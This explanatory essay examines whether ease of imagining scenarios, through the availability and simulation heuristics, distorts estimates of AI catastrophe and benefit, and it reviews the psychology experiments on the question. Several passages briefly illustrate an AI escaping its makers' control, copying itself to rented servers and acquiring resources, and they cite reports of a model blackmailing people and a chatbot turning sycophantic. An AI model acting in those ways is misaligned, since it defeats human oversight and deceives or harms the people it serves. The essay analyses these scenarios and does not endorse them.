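# Does ease of imagining a scenario distort estimates of AI risks and benefits?

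## What it means for ease of imagining to distort an estimate

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) often put a number on the chance that it ends in catastrophe, and their numbers are far apart. Catastrophe here means human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, caused by AI. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy estimates a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks the chance is effectively zero. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* reported that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance in 2025 to a more loosely defined outcome, that things go "really really badly".

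There have been no AI catastrophes, so there is no base rate (a record of how often such events have happened in comparable cases) to show which estimate is closest. When asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe before 2100, a forecaster may instead try to picture one. For example, a system might escape its makers' control, copy itself, and get hold of money. The forecaster's estimate rises if the whole story is easy to imagine and falls if some step is hard to imagine, such as software overpowering people who could unplug it. Psychologists have studied this habit since the early 1970s. The question is whether it biases estimates of AI's dangers and benefits, in which direction, and by how much.

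### The availability heuristic

The availability heuristic is a quick and usually serviceable mental shortcut in which people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples or scenarios come to mind. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described it in *Availability* (1973). In their best-known demonstration, they chose five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) that appear more often as the third letter than as the first in English words of three or more letters. They asked 152 people which position was more common for each consonant. 105 people chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate favoured it by two to one. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people find it easier to think of words beginning with K than words with K in third place, and mistake this ease for frequency.

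The finding holds up well, but the explanation is less secure. The *Availability* entry in a replication database kept by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists a successful repeat from 2016 with about 2,900 participants, whose average answer leaned towards the first position by half a standard deviation. But Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, took up an older complaint that the five letters are atypical. Twelve of the twenty English consonants are more common in first position, so someone who knew only this would get the five wrong without relying on ease. They worked with German-speaking students, compared the first position with the second, and measured ease by giving students ten seconds to write down words. For every letter, the typical student found at least as many words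 with the letter in first place. If people judged by ease, they would therefore never favour the second position. But people did favour it for several letters, and their estimates rose and fell with the true frequencies, though less steeply.

This objection doesn't apply to another of the 1973 experiments. Tversky and Kahneman played people a recorded list of 39 names, 19 of them famous people of one sex and 20 of them less famous people of the other. People recalled more of the famous names, and 80 of the 99 asked whether the list had more men or women wrongly picked the sex with the famous names.

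The last section of the 1973 paper is the most relevant to AI, because nobody can recall an AI catastrophe and the section covers events that seem too unique for the past to be a guide. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge such events by building scenarios, stories that lead from the present to the outcome, and take the difficulty of building one as a clue to how likely the outcome is. If people can't come up with a decent scenario, they treat the event as next to impossible. Tversky and Kahneman offered this as speculation and ran no experiment on it, and they later developed it as the "simulation heuristic".

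Imaginability is how easily a person can picture an event or a path leading to it. Vividness is how concrete, sensory and emotionally striking a description or mental picture is. The two often go together, but not always. A film about robot armies may be vivid without giving viewers a believable path from today's software to the battle scenes. A dry memo on how an AI system might copy itself to outside servers could make the path easy to follow without any striking imagery.

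### When ease of imagining is evidence

The shortcut usually works because frequent things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. Tversky and Kahneman therefore called ease a valid clue to frequency. Some sources of ease are better guides to frequency than others. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) compared how people in the United States, Germany and Switzerland ranked causes of death with the true rankings. The number of cases people knew of in their own social circles followed the true order more closely than media coverage did, though the gap was small in the German data.

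Picturing a route can also be a real discovery. If a forecaster learns for the first time of a workable way for an AI system to get a dangerous pathogen made, a higher estimate is correct, even though a story contains no new observations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, discuss a similar puzzle on the book's website, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* A chess player knows all the rules, and the rules fix every consequence, but the player can still learn from a stronger player's surprising move because nobody can work out all the consequences in advance. A forecaster can likewise learn from a good scenario about consequences they hadn't worked out.

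A rise in someone's estimate after reading a scenario doesn't by itself show that the scenario misled them. The rise is a distortion if the reader already knew how the outcome could come about, or if the estimate rises more than the new information justifies. It is also a distortion if the scenario is easy to imagine for reasons unrelated to the facts. Tversky and Kahneman's example is a person who thinks accidental nuclear war more likely after watching a film about one. They later pointed out in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) that ease of imagining can mislead in both directions. An expedition will look very dangerous if someone vividly describes many possible mishaps, and too safe if the real dangers are hard to conceive of.

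### Three tests of distortion

Nobody can look up the true probability of an AI catastrophe and compare. There are still three ways to catch an estimate going wrong.

One way to detect distortion is to change something that has no bearing on the facts and see whether the estimate moves. Tversky and Kahneman did this with a grid of six rows, each holding five X's and one O. A path through the grid takes one symbol from each row, and people were asked whether more paths have six X's or five X's and one O. Of 73 people, 54 said six X's. Another group got the same problem as a card game, in which six players each draw from a deck that is five-sixths X. Of those 82 people, 71 thought five X's and one O was the more common result. They were right, since the chance of exactly one O is 6 × (1/6) × (5/6)⁵, or about 40%, and the chance of six X's is (5/6)⁶, or about 33%. Single paths are easy to see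 in the grid, especially paths of all X's, while the deck draws attention to the proportions.

Another is to look for estimates that contradict each other. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and an 8% chance of one that begins with an engineered pandemic. That person has made a mistake whatever AI turns out to do, because the narrower event cannot happen without the broader one. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Estimates also contradict each other if a forecaster's probabilities for several routes to catastrophe that cannot happen together add up to more than the same forecaster's probability of catastrophe by any route.

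The remaining test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It requires questions whose outcomes are known. A similar test compares people's guesses about frequencies with official statistics. Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues made this comparison for causes of death in *Judged frequency of lethal events* (1978). People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also exaggerated particular causes, and the researchers' possible explanations included how memorable and how imaginable a death was. Telling people to avoid the error did not help them correct it.

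Writers on risk have cited that study for decades as proof that people overestimate how common dramatic deaths are because the news dwells on them. Pachur reanalyzed the original data along with two later datasets that covered the same list of deaths. The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three, but people overestimated them only in the American data from 1978. Overall, the evidence was about seven times more likely if drama made no difference to people's errors than if it did. The samples are small (74, 45 and 85 people), and Pachur was testing judgments of how often things happen, which differ from forecasts of something new. Still, vivid material evidently does not automatically change people's estimates. Pachur suggests that people consider where a remembered case came from, and someone who does that might discount a film about killer robots.

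If two groups answer the same question with 3% and 9% because it was worded differently, at least one figure is wrong, but both might be too low or both too high. A contradiction also reveals an error without showing its direction. Calibration can show the direction, but nobody could score a forecast of extinction that came true, so the evidence has to come from smaller questions about AI that have already been resolved. Even there, a poor score might have causes other than ease of imagining.

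### Which way the error might run

Among people who think imaginability matters for AI, there is no agreement about which way it pushes.

Some think ease of imagining makes catastrophe look too likely, because the end of the world is a gripping story. Tversky and Kahneman described the mechanism in 1973. People dwell on extreme outcomes, which makes those outcomes easier to bring to mind and so seem more probable than they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a related worry "good-story bias". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar criticism of the evidence Yudkowsky and Soares offer for the view that AI systems have alien drives. It goes through six lines of evidence, including a model that blackmailed people and a chatbot that became extremely sycophantic after an update, and argues that none of them supports the theory. Availability suggests one reason such incidents might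 persuade people more than they should, which is that the blackmail is easier to remember than the uneventful conversations the same models had.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people make the opposite error: someone who has to see the exact route to catastrophe before believing in it will underestimate the risk. They compare an AI much smarter than people to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A person playing against Stockfish can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does, but can easily predict that it will win. In the same way, they think that as such an AI improves, its success becomes easier to predict even though its methods become harder to predict.

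They accept that any particular story is improbable. Their book tells one story of extinction at length, and in *Resources for Part II* they call it one possibility among many, whose likelihood shrinks with each choice the storyteller makes. A story built on ten choices, each with a 70% chance of being right, has about a 3% chance of being right overall. They claim that the other branches also end in extinction. Their argument depends on this claim, but the chess comparison assumes it instead of showing it, because a chess game starts with equal armies. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, a fairly weak player, played Stockfish with a material advantage. Titotal lost every game with an extra knight, and won about 2% with an extra rook, half with two extra bishops, and around 90% with an extra queen. These are rough figures from one amateur, but they show that you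 can predict the winner only if you know the starting position. For AI, that means knowing what resources a system could get and how quickly, and working this out takes a good deal of imagining how it could get them.

Well before the book, Yudkowsky (2008) applied this psychology to disasters in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, arguing that people probably underrate extinction because nobody has lived through one. He compared them to residents of flood plains, who tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. The chapter also warned that added detail can make a scenario seem more likely. In an experiment it cited, one group of professional forecasters judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and another judged the chance of the same break together with a Russian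 invasion of Poland. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although both events together could not be more likely than the break alone. Yudkowsky added that detail can also make danger seem smaller. A reassurance that some technology is harmless because of A, B, C, D and E sounds solid, although every part of it may have to hold. People tend to overestimate the chance that a string of likely things will all happen and to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will. Seven independent safeguards that each work 90% of the time will all work only 48% of the time.

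The AI researcher Andrew Critch reached a similar conclusion about developers through a different argument. There is no mature science for telling whether humanity could collectively stop an AI system once it was released, so Critch argued that developers must rely on intuition to interpret their test results, and intuition has known biases. People overrate their control over events, believe that bad things are more likely to happen to others, come to like what they see often, and stick with failing projects. Critch picked these biases partly because they had replicated well when many psychology findings had not. But none of them depends on how easily a developer can picture disaster, so if developers do underrate the danger, imaginability may have little to do with it.

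Another claim is that people underestimate the chance of good outcomes because those outcomes are vague. Extinction is a single event with a clear ending. A good future with AI would probably consist of many improvements in medicine, work and wealth, spread over decades, and no one scene captures them all. If people judge the likelihood of a singular event by the stories they can tell about it, they will probably underestimate a future that has no story. Some forecasters have tried to supply one. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose earlier scenario *AI 2027* pictured AI going badly wrong, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a blueprint for the best case, which Foster describes in *Automating Humanity's Doom*. Such a detailed plan can correct an estimate that was too low, but it can also push one too high, as Yudkowsky's A-to-E reassurance does.

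Vagueness does not necessarily lower an estimate. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people dwell on highly desirable outcomes, such as winning a sweepstake, as well as on dreadful ones. Estimates of good and bad futures are also linked, because the probabilities of good, bad and middling futures must add up to 100% if they cover every possibility. A forecaster who gives too little probability to good futures must therefore give too much to bad or middling ones.

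## Psychological models of how imagining affects judged probability

In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) developed an idea they had only sketched in 1973, that people might judge the probability of a unique event by trying to build a story that ends in it. They distinguished retrieving an instance from memory, such as a word beginning with K, from constructing one. Researchers had mostly studied retrieval, but a forecaster thinking about an AI catastrophe has to construct the scenario.

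### The simulation heuristic

People use the simulation heuristic when they judge how probable an outcome is by how easily their mental model of the situation produces it. One of Kahneman and Tversky's examples was the question of how likely American forces were to intervene in the next decade to secure the oilfields of Saudi Arabia. Someone answering it has a rough model of international politics, including the governments involved, what they want and how they usually react. Starting from the present day, they look for a path to intervention, such as a revolution that cuts off the oil and leads Washington to send troops. They treat the ease of finding a path without unusual events as a measure of how strongly the situation tends towards intervention, and report it as a probability.

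A statistician can do something similar with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model thousands of times with random inputs and counts how often each outcome appears. The person thinking about the oilfields has no such count and relies on how easy the outcome is to imagine. Their picture of the world may be mistaken, and even if it is right, ease of imagining may be a poor guide to how often the outcome would occur.

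Questions with an "if" in them are also difficult because people can imagine the same condition in different ways. Kahneman and Tversky asked what would follow if civil war broke out in Saudi Arabia. One could add the war to the world as it is, or first change whatever would have made the war unsurprising. Many questions about AI have this form. Asked what would follow if AI systems could do all the work of human scientists by 2030, one forecaster may picture today's world with a very capable program added. Another may also picture the huge data centres, rich companies and worried governments that would probably have come with it. Their answers could differ widely even if neither has reasoned badly.

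Kahneman and Tversky's own experiments were about the past. They told students about a Mr Jones, who died when a drugged teenager drove a truck into his car at a junction, and asked how his family would finish the sentence "If only...". When the story said Jones had driven home by an unusual route, 33 students changed the route and two changed the time he left. When it said he had left work early, 16 changed the time and eight changed the route. Nobody mentioned that he would have been safe if he had reached the junction two or three seconds sooner.

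Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people prefer to change a story by replacing something unusual with something normal, which they called a downhill change. People rarely make uphill changes, which introduce something unlikely. They also tend to change something about the person they are paying attention to. In a version that told students more about the truck driver, 68% of those who played the driver's relatives removed him from the scene, while 28% of those who played Jones's relatives mentioned him at all. These experiments did not test whether people forecast the way they rewrite the past. If they do, a forecaster who focuses on an AI system will vary what the system does and leave governments, rival companies and network engineers much as they are.

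### Two errors that simulation should produce

According to Kahneman and Tversky, a good scenario connects the present to the outcome through a series of intermediate events, none of which is an unlikely turn. They had noticed informally that people judge a scenario far more by its weakest link than by how many links it has. Adding steps therefore does little to lower people's estimates, although each uncertain step makes the whole scenario less likely to come true. Extra steps can even raise the estimate if the route to the outcome isn't obvious. For example, "AI disempowers humanity" sounds fanciful to many people, but it may sound more possible if a system first finds a security flaw, then copies itself to rented servers, earns money through online work, and pays people to run a laboratory for it.

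Kahneman and Tversky also expected people telling a story to pick its "joints", events that are hard to predict from what came before and that change what comes after. From this they derived their first predicted error, that people overrate outcomes that come about through dramatic events and underrate those that come about through slow, incremental change. They offered this as a hypothesis and said that research on the subject was lacking.

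They did not discuss AI, but the hypothesis is easy to apply to it. A sudden takeover has obvious turning points, such as the night the system escapes or the hour it disables the power grid. A gradual loss of control has few. Companies might hand their purchasing to AI systems, then their hiring, then their strategy, while officials come to rely on advice they can no longer check. If the hypothesis is right, forecasters will attribute too much of the risk to a sudden takeover and too little to a gradual loss of control. Someone who pictures only takeovers and finds them far-fetched may also underestimate the total risk. Among benefits, the announcement of a cure for cancer is easier to picture than hundreds of small gains in diagnosis, drug manufacture and hospital scheduling, which together might save as many lives.

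The other error they predicted was a bias towards outcomes with one plausible path and against outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose a plan for developing AI safely has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The chance that the whole plan works is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone who judges the plan by its weakest step will feel that the chance is nearer 80%.

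Now suppose that a catastrophe could come about by ten independent routes, each with a 3% chance. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.97^10, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one is about 26%. A forecaster who considers the routes one by one will find each far-fetched and may answer 3% or less. The safe outcome and the catastrophe in this example have similar probabilities, 33% and 26%, but they look like 80% and 3% when each is judged by its best single story.

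The same error can make people too worried. If the five-step story ends in an AI takeover, the takeover will feel nearly certain even though its chance is 33%. If AI could also turn out well in ten separate ways, each unlikely, a forecaster will overlook most of their combined 26% chance. Whether the error makes someone too gloomy or too hopeful about AI depends on which outcome has the more convincing story.

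Kahneman and Tversky were most worried about plans. They expected people to be too optimistic about plans, because a plan is a chain of steps that each look likely to work, and plans fail because of surprises. This is relevant both to a company's plan for keeping its AI systems safe and to stories in which an AI system carries out its own plan. A forecaster who follows the system's plan step by step may overlook the many small things that could go wrong for the system.

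If ten routes to catastrophe each have a 3% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 26% only if the routes are independent. If all ten depend on one condition, such as AI systems having goals that conflict with their developers' goals, they may happen together or not at all, and the total could be as low as 3%. If no two could happen together, the total would be 30%. A long list of routes is therefore good reason to raise an estimate only if the routes would fail for different reasons. A list can also raise people's estimates for a psychological reason, because people often judge an event more probable when its parts are named. Psychologists explain this effect with support theory.

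### Where the material for a simulation comes from

Kahneman and Tversky did not explain in detail what people build their mental models from. Memory is one likely source, since amnesia can damage people's ability to think about their own futures as well as their pasts (Markman and Dyczewski, *Mental Simulation*). In *Imagining the Future* (2024), the economists Bordalo, Burro and colleagues turned this connection between memory and thinking about the future into a mathematical model of how people estimate new risks.

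In the model, someone estimating a risk either reports a statistic they remember from the news or from experts, or draws on an experience, which may be their own, a friend's, or something they learned from the media. The chance that a particular experience comes to mind is its similarity to the event divided by the total similarity of all the experiences in the person's memory. Each new experience therefore makes the others less likely to come to mind, which psychologists call interference.

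The person then tries to imagine the event with the help of whatever came to mind. The more similar the memory is to the event, the more likely they are to succeed. Remembering a death from pneumonia, for example, helps someone imagine a death from COVID, though it isn't one. The average answer of many people with the same memories is:

estimate = (1 − θ) × statistic + θ × memory-based estimate

The memory-based estimate is the sum, over all memories, of the chance of recalling each memory multiplied by the chance of imagining the event using that memory. θ (theta) ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much people rely on experience instead of the statistic.

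An invented example shows how memories can raise an estimate. Suppose people are estimating the chance that an AI system will black out their city in the next five years. They have seen an expert figure of 1% and rely on it half the time, so θ is 0.5. They also have ten loosely related memories, such as power cuts and crashed computers. Each memory has a similarity of 0.1 to the event and gives them a 3% chance of imagining it, so their memory-based estimate is 3%. Their overall estimate is half of 1% plus half of 3%, which is 2%.

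They then watch a gripping film in which an AI system shuts off a city's power. The film has a similarity of 0.5, and recalling it gives a 60% chance of imagining the blackout. The similarities now add up to 1.5, so the film comes to mind a third of the time and the older memories two thirds of the time. The memory-based estimate becomes a third of 60% plus two thirds of 3%, or 22%. The overall estimate, half of 1% plus half of 22%, rises from 2% to 11.5%, although neither the power grid nor any AI system has changed.

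The formula has no term for whether a memory is true. A film counts as much as a news report unless people see it as less similar to the real event. That may be too simple, since Pachur's reanalysis of judgments about causes of death suggested that people give some weight to where a remembered case came from.

The model also explains how people can underestimate a risk. A new memory raises the estimate if it helps the person imagine the event more than their other memories do on average, and lowers it if it helps less. Suppose that the people who saw the film also collect ten memories of burglaries, floods and illnesses, each with a similarity of 0.1 and no use for imagining a blackout caused by AI. The film now comes to mind only a fifth of the time, and the overall estimate falls from about 12% to about 7%.

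People can also underestimate a danger because nothing in their memory resembles it. If the expert figure in the example were 20%, and correct, people with only the original ten memories would answer half of 20% plus half of 3%, which is 11.5%. The same memories led them to overestimate a 1% risk. Bordalo and colleagues prove more generally that people who draw on irrelevant memories will overestimate an event's probability if it is below some threshold and underestimate it if it is above that threshold.

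The paper mentions the advent of AI as a new shock that people have to judge without experience, but its data are about other risks. The formula assumes an accurate statistic, and AI catastrophe has none, only expert guesses that are far apart. A forecaster who trusts none of the guesses has only memories to go on, so forecasters would disagree partly because different things come to mind. Someone who has studied colonial conquest may find an AI takeover similar to it. An engineer who has spent twenty years with software that never quite worked may think of that instead and give a much lower number, but neither memory shows whose estimate is closer to the truth.

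### Tests on COVID and cyberattacks

The model was developed to explain why people overestimated the risk of dying from COVID and disagreed widely about it. In three surveys in 2020, before there were vaccines, Bordalo and colleagues asked 4,525 people in the United States to estimate how many of 1,000 people who catch COVID would die. The median answer was equivalent to 3.3% and the mean to 8.6%, while scientific estimates at the time were about 0.68%. The middle half of the answers ran from 1.2% to 11%.

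People aged 18 to 30 put their own chance of dying, if infected with COVID, at 8% on average, when it was about 0.01%. Those over about 70 put theirs at 3.6%, when it was about 4.7%. In the model, older people give lower estimates because they have many more memories of other troubles, which crowd out thoughts of COVID deaths.

People who had been in hospital in the past year for something other than COVID estimated that 11.8% of people infected with COVID would die, while everyone else estimated 7.9%. Those who had lived through hardships unrelated to health, such as poverty or military service, tended to give lower estimates. People who had survived COVID also gave higher estimates of how many others would die. This would make sense if having had the disease makes it easier to imagine dying of it, whereas treating their own survival as evidence should have lowered their estimates.

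These surveys are weak evidence for the model, because Bordalo and colleagues designed it to explain them. People's hardships were also not randomly assigned, and the measured factors together explained only about 13% of the variation in answers. A simpler explanation is that some people just give high numbers. Those who overestimated how many Americans have red hair also gave higher COVID estimates, 12.2% in the top third against 7.0% in the bottom third. But the same people mostly reacted more strongly to their own experiences, whether those were linked to pessimism or optimism, which a habit of giving high numbers would not explain. The difference between the groups was of borderline statistical significance.

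The stronger test is a preregistered experiment from May 2023, which randomly divided 3,000 people into four groups. One group had to recall an experience of identity theft, another a time of financial struggle, and a third the loss of a loved one to illness. Those who had been through the experience answered four short questions about it. The fourth group was not asked to recall anything. Everyone then estimated the chance that a major cyberattack would seriously affect them in the next five years, and how many of 1,000 people like them it would affect. Later they rated various experiences from 1 to 7 for similarity to a cyberattack. Identity theft averaged 5.95, financial struggle 3.22 and bereavement 1.95.

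The main analysis covered the 2,090 people who passed a numeracy check. Being in the identity-theft group raised estimates by 0.15 standard deviations, and being in the financial-struggle group raised them by 0.14. The bereavement group showed no reliable change on average. But among people who saw losing a loved one as fairly similar to a cyberattack, recalling such a loss raised estimates by about 0.2 standard deviations. People evidently differ in what reminds them of a danger, so a group's average can hide an effect on some of its members.

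These effects are small, but they meet one test for distortion, because asking people about something they had already experienced told them nothing new about cyberattacks. The reminder of identity theft might have pushed estimates too high, or corrected people who had forgotten something relevant. The evidence for interference was also weaker than the evidence for similarity. The researchers expected recalling one experience to weaken the influence of the others, but they found this clearly only among people whose answers to an unrelated question about snowfall suggested that they relied heavily on experience.

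### Ease, content or temporary belief

Psychologists disagree about why imagining an event would raise its judged probability. On one account, people respond to how easy it feels to bring examples or reasons to mind (ease of retrieval). On another, they respond to what comes to mind and how much. Ease and amount usually go together, since someone who thinks of reasons easily will often think of many.

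In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the ease of recalling examples from the number recalled. They asked people to write down either six or twelve times they had been assertive, and then to rate how assertive they were. People who wrote twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness but had found the task harder, and they rated themselves as less assertive than those who wrote six. The difficulty of recall seemed to have influenced them more than the examples did. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, pooled 263 studies with this kind of design and found a medium-sized effect, which publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive results) might have inflated by up to a third. Felt ease accounted for only about a third to a half of the effect, so it must have other causes too. For instance, people who strain to find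 a twelfth example may think of times when they weren't assertive.

Even that may be too generous. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a reanalysis on a blog about the reliability of psychology, found that seven data points, each from fewer than ten people, had raised the pooled estimate. When larger studies were given more weight, the corrected effect was practically zero. A new analysis of published tests gave the same result. It found that 83% of the tests were statistically significant, while the pattern of results implied that only about 8% would have been if researchers had published everything. The original experiment also failed to replicate in a nationally representative sample of 1,323 people. Another attempt with 661 people, reported in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021), failed too. In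 three of that paper's four studies, people felt the difference in difficulty, but it had no detectable effect on their judgments.

Some of the surviving evidence comes from judgments about things people don't know well, such as how expensive a shop is. People know much less about AI takeovers than about their own assertiveness, so the feeling of ease could still affect their judgments about AI. If it does, a forecaster who has to list twelve ways AI could cause a catastrophe should struggle, conclude that there are few, and give a lower estimate than one who has to list two. Similarly, asking a pessimist to list a dozen good outcomes would make them more pessimistic about AI's benefits.

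Markman and Dyczewski describe an experiment in which this kind of backfiring seemed to happen. People who had to think of ten ways a nineteenth-century war could have ended differently became more convinced that the real ending was inevitable, while people who had to think of two became less convinced. But the lead researcher, Lawrence Sanna, later retracted eight articles amid suspicion of fraud, including one on ease of retrieval, according to Replication Index. The result is therefore not a good reason to avoid long lists.

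If estimates depend on the content of what people imagine, the forecaster with twelve routes should give a higher estimate than the one with two, however hard the list was to write. One good new route should also raise the estimate more than several weak ones. The model of Bordalo and colleagues mostly fits this view, because in it estimates depend on which memories come up and how similar they are to the event, with no separate role for a feeling of effort. *Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity* (Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard, 2017) reports a small study that is consistent with this view. In it, 44 people recalled events from their own lives, imagined how each could have gone better or worse, and rated the results. Plausibility correlated at about 0.41 with how closely the imagined version resembled the real event, but more weakly with ease of imagining, at 0.22 for better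 versions and 0.15 for worse ones. For AI, this would mean that a scenario with familiar companies, politics and software raises estimates more than an equally easy-to-imagine one set in a strange world.

Derek Koehler proposed a different explanation in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). In many experiments, people who imagined or explained a possible event became more confident that it would happen. Koehler argued that to imagine or explain an event, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. This assumption changes how they see the problem and leads them to interpret ambiguous evidence in the event's favour, look for more supporting evidence and stop considering other possibilities. Some of the extra confidence remains after the task.

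On Koehler's account, any task that has a forecaster assume a catastrophe will happen should raise their estimate of its probability, even if the task was difficult and taught them nothing. Someone who writes a history of the 2030s that ends in a takeover has to interpret today's events as leading to it. Writing a history that ends in abundance should lower the estimate. Hirt and Markman (1995) write in *Multiple Explanation* that Koehler thought explaining a different outcome "breaks the inertia" of the first assumption. If so, forecasters who write both histories should end up closer to their original estimates than those who write only one.

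Temporary belief may not be necessary, though. *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination* (Rivadulla-Duró, 2025) argues that memory handles mental images much as it handles things people have really seen, even when they know the images are imaginary. For example, people who fear dogs become less afraid after repeatedly picturing calm encounters with dogs, though they never mistake those encounters for real ones. This account is about sensory images, so it implies that watching a film of an AI takeover, or vividly picturing one, would raise estimates of AI risk more than reading a dry memo with the same plot. On Koehler's account, the memo should raise estimates too, provided that its readers have to treat the takeover as true while they read.

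## Experiments in which people imagine an event and then judge its likelihood

Koehler tried to explain a set of experiments that psychologists had been running since the 1970s. In the simplest version, researchers randomly assign some people to imagine an event and others to imagine a different one or nothing, then ask everyone how likely the first event is. People who imagined it usually give higher estimates, although the task gives them no information about the world that the others lack.

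### Elections, arrests and cable television

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. The students already knew that either man could win, so the task didn't alert them to a possibility they had missed. The experiment can't show which group's estimates were less accurate, because it only compares one imagined victory with the other, and although Carter won, a single election doesn't reveal what the right probability had been.

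In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the reigning college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious match held after the regular season. But the two groups did not differ in the win-loss record they predicted, which is odd, because a team that is more likely to be invited should also win more games. Perhaps a bowl invitation is a single striking event that fits easily into an imagined good season, while people work out a win-loss record in another way. Or the bowl result may have been due to chance, since only one of the two measures differed between the groups.

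Carroll also asked some of the students in both experiments to explain the event they had imagined. Earlier researchers had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, and attributed this to people inventing causes for it. The students who explained the event gave much the same estimates as those who had only imagined it. Carroll concluded that the event had simply become easier to imagine, as the availability heuristic would suggest.

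The effect occurs with both pleasant and unpleasant events. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and in both cases people came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) describes those experiments and a test with homeowners. Some homeowners imagined watching and enjoying cable television, which was new at the time, while others only heard about it. When they later had the chance to subscribe, about 47% of the first group did, compared with about 20% of the second.

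That is a large difference, and because it is in people's behavior, it is harder to dismiss as an attempt to please the researchers. But homeowners choose whether to subscribe. If imagining evenings in front of the television made people want the service, they were right to think themselves more likely to buy it. The same reasoning applies to any experiment about events that people can bring about themselves. The election, the football season and the arrest are better tests of distortion, because imagining them does little or nothing to make them happen.

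### When the event is hard to imagine

If the ease of imagining an event raises estimates of its likelihood, imagining something difficult should raise them less, or even lower them. Sherman and colleagues tested this by telling students that an invented disease was spreading on campus. The symptoms were easy to picture for some students, such as tiredness, headaches and aching muscles, and hard to picture for others, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Some students only read the description, while others had to imagine catching the disease and having the symptoms.

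Imagining a disease with easy-to-imagine symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch it, while imagining one with hard-to-imagine symptoms made them think they were less likely to. Students who only read about the hard-to-imagine symptoms had the same information, so the lower estimates can't be due to an inflamed liver sounding rarer than a headache. Something about struggling to imagine the symptoms lowered the estimates.

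This is the most direct evidence from these experiments that difficulty imagining an event can lower its judged likelihood, just as ease can raise it. It bears on the claim of Yudkowsky and Soares that people underrate dangers whose workings they can't picture. The result doesn't show whether the students took the difficulty of imagining the disease as a sign that it was unlikely to affect them, or formed a thin, unconvincing picture of being ill and judged by that. The model of Bordalo and colleagues would also predict the result, because most students have had headaches and few can remember anything resembling an inflamed liver.

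Levi and Pryor (1987), in *Use of the availability heuristic in probability estimates of future events*, asked people about a 1984 presidential campaign debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale, and compared imagining the outcome with imagining reasons for it. Imagining reasons why a candidate would win shifted people's estimates, but picturing the win alone did not. This seems to conflict with Carroll's finding that explaining an outcome added nothing to the effect of imagining it. One possible explanation is that people who imagine a candidate winning an election think of reasons unprompted, because the campaign is long, whereas they can picture a debate winner without any idea of how the debate went. If so, imagining how an outcome comes about moves estimates more than vividly picturing the outcome itself.

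How easily people imagine an event can also depend on the wording of a number. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, Jonathan Koehler and Laura Macchi (2004) had mock jurors read murder cases in which the defendant's DNA matched a sample from the crime, but the defendant called the match a coincidence. (Jonathan Koehler is a different person from Derek Koehler, who proposed the temporary-belief account.) They varied the wording of the match statistic to make it easier or harder to imagine other people whose DNA would also match. In two experiments, jurors seemed to take the defendant's claim more seriously when such people were easy to imagine. Some of the wording changes that influenced them should have made no difference.

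Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a matching profile. A lawyer can say that an innocent person has a 0.1% chance of matching, or that about 500 people in a city of 500,000 would match. The second wording makes it easier for jurors to picture the other people who match, which is useful here. If there is no other evidence, the defendant is just one of about 500 people who fit, and a juror who hears only "0.1%" may wrongly take it as the chance that the defendant is innocent. The jurors' answers depended on something irrelevant, so some of them must have been wrong, but not necessarily those who found the coincidence easy to imagine.

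### Imagining the same event repeatedly

People in these experiments imagined an event once. Someone who works on AI risk may go over the same takeover scenario for years, so it matters whether repetition raises estimates further.

Karl Szpunar and Daniel Schacter found in 2013 that repeatedly imagining events in one's own future made them seem more plausible, especially if the events were emotional. Plausibility rose most for events that also became easier to imagine and more detailed. A later brain-imaging study, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, found the same pattern in 22 people. The events they had imagined more often had an average plausibility rating of 2.93, compared with 2.60 for those they had imagined less often, and an average detail rating of 3.70, compared with 3.03.

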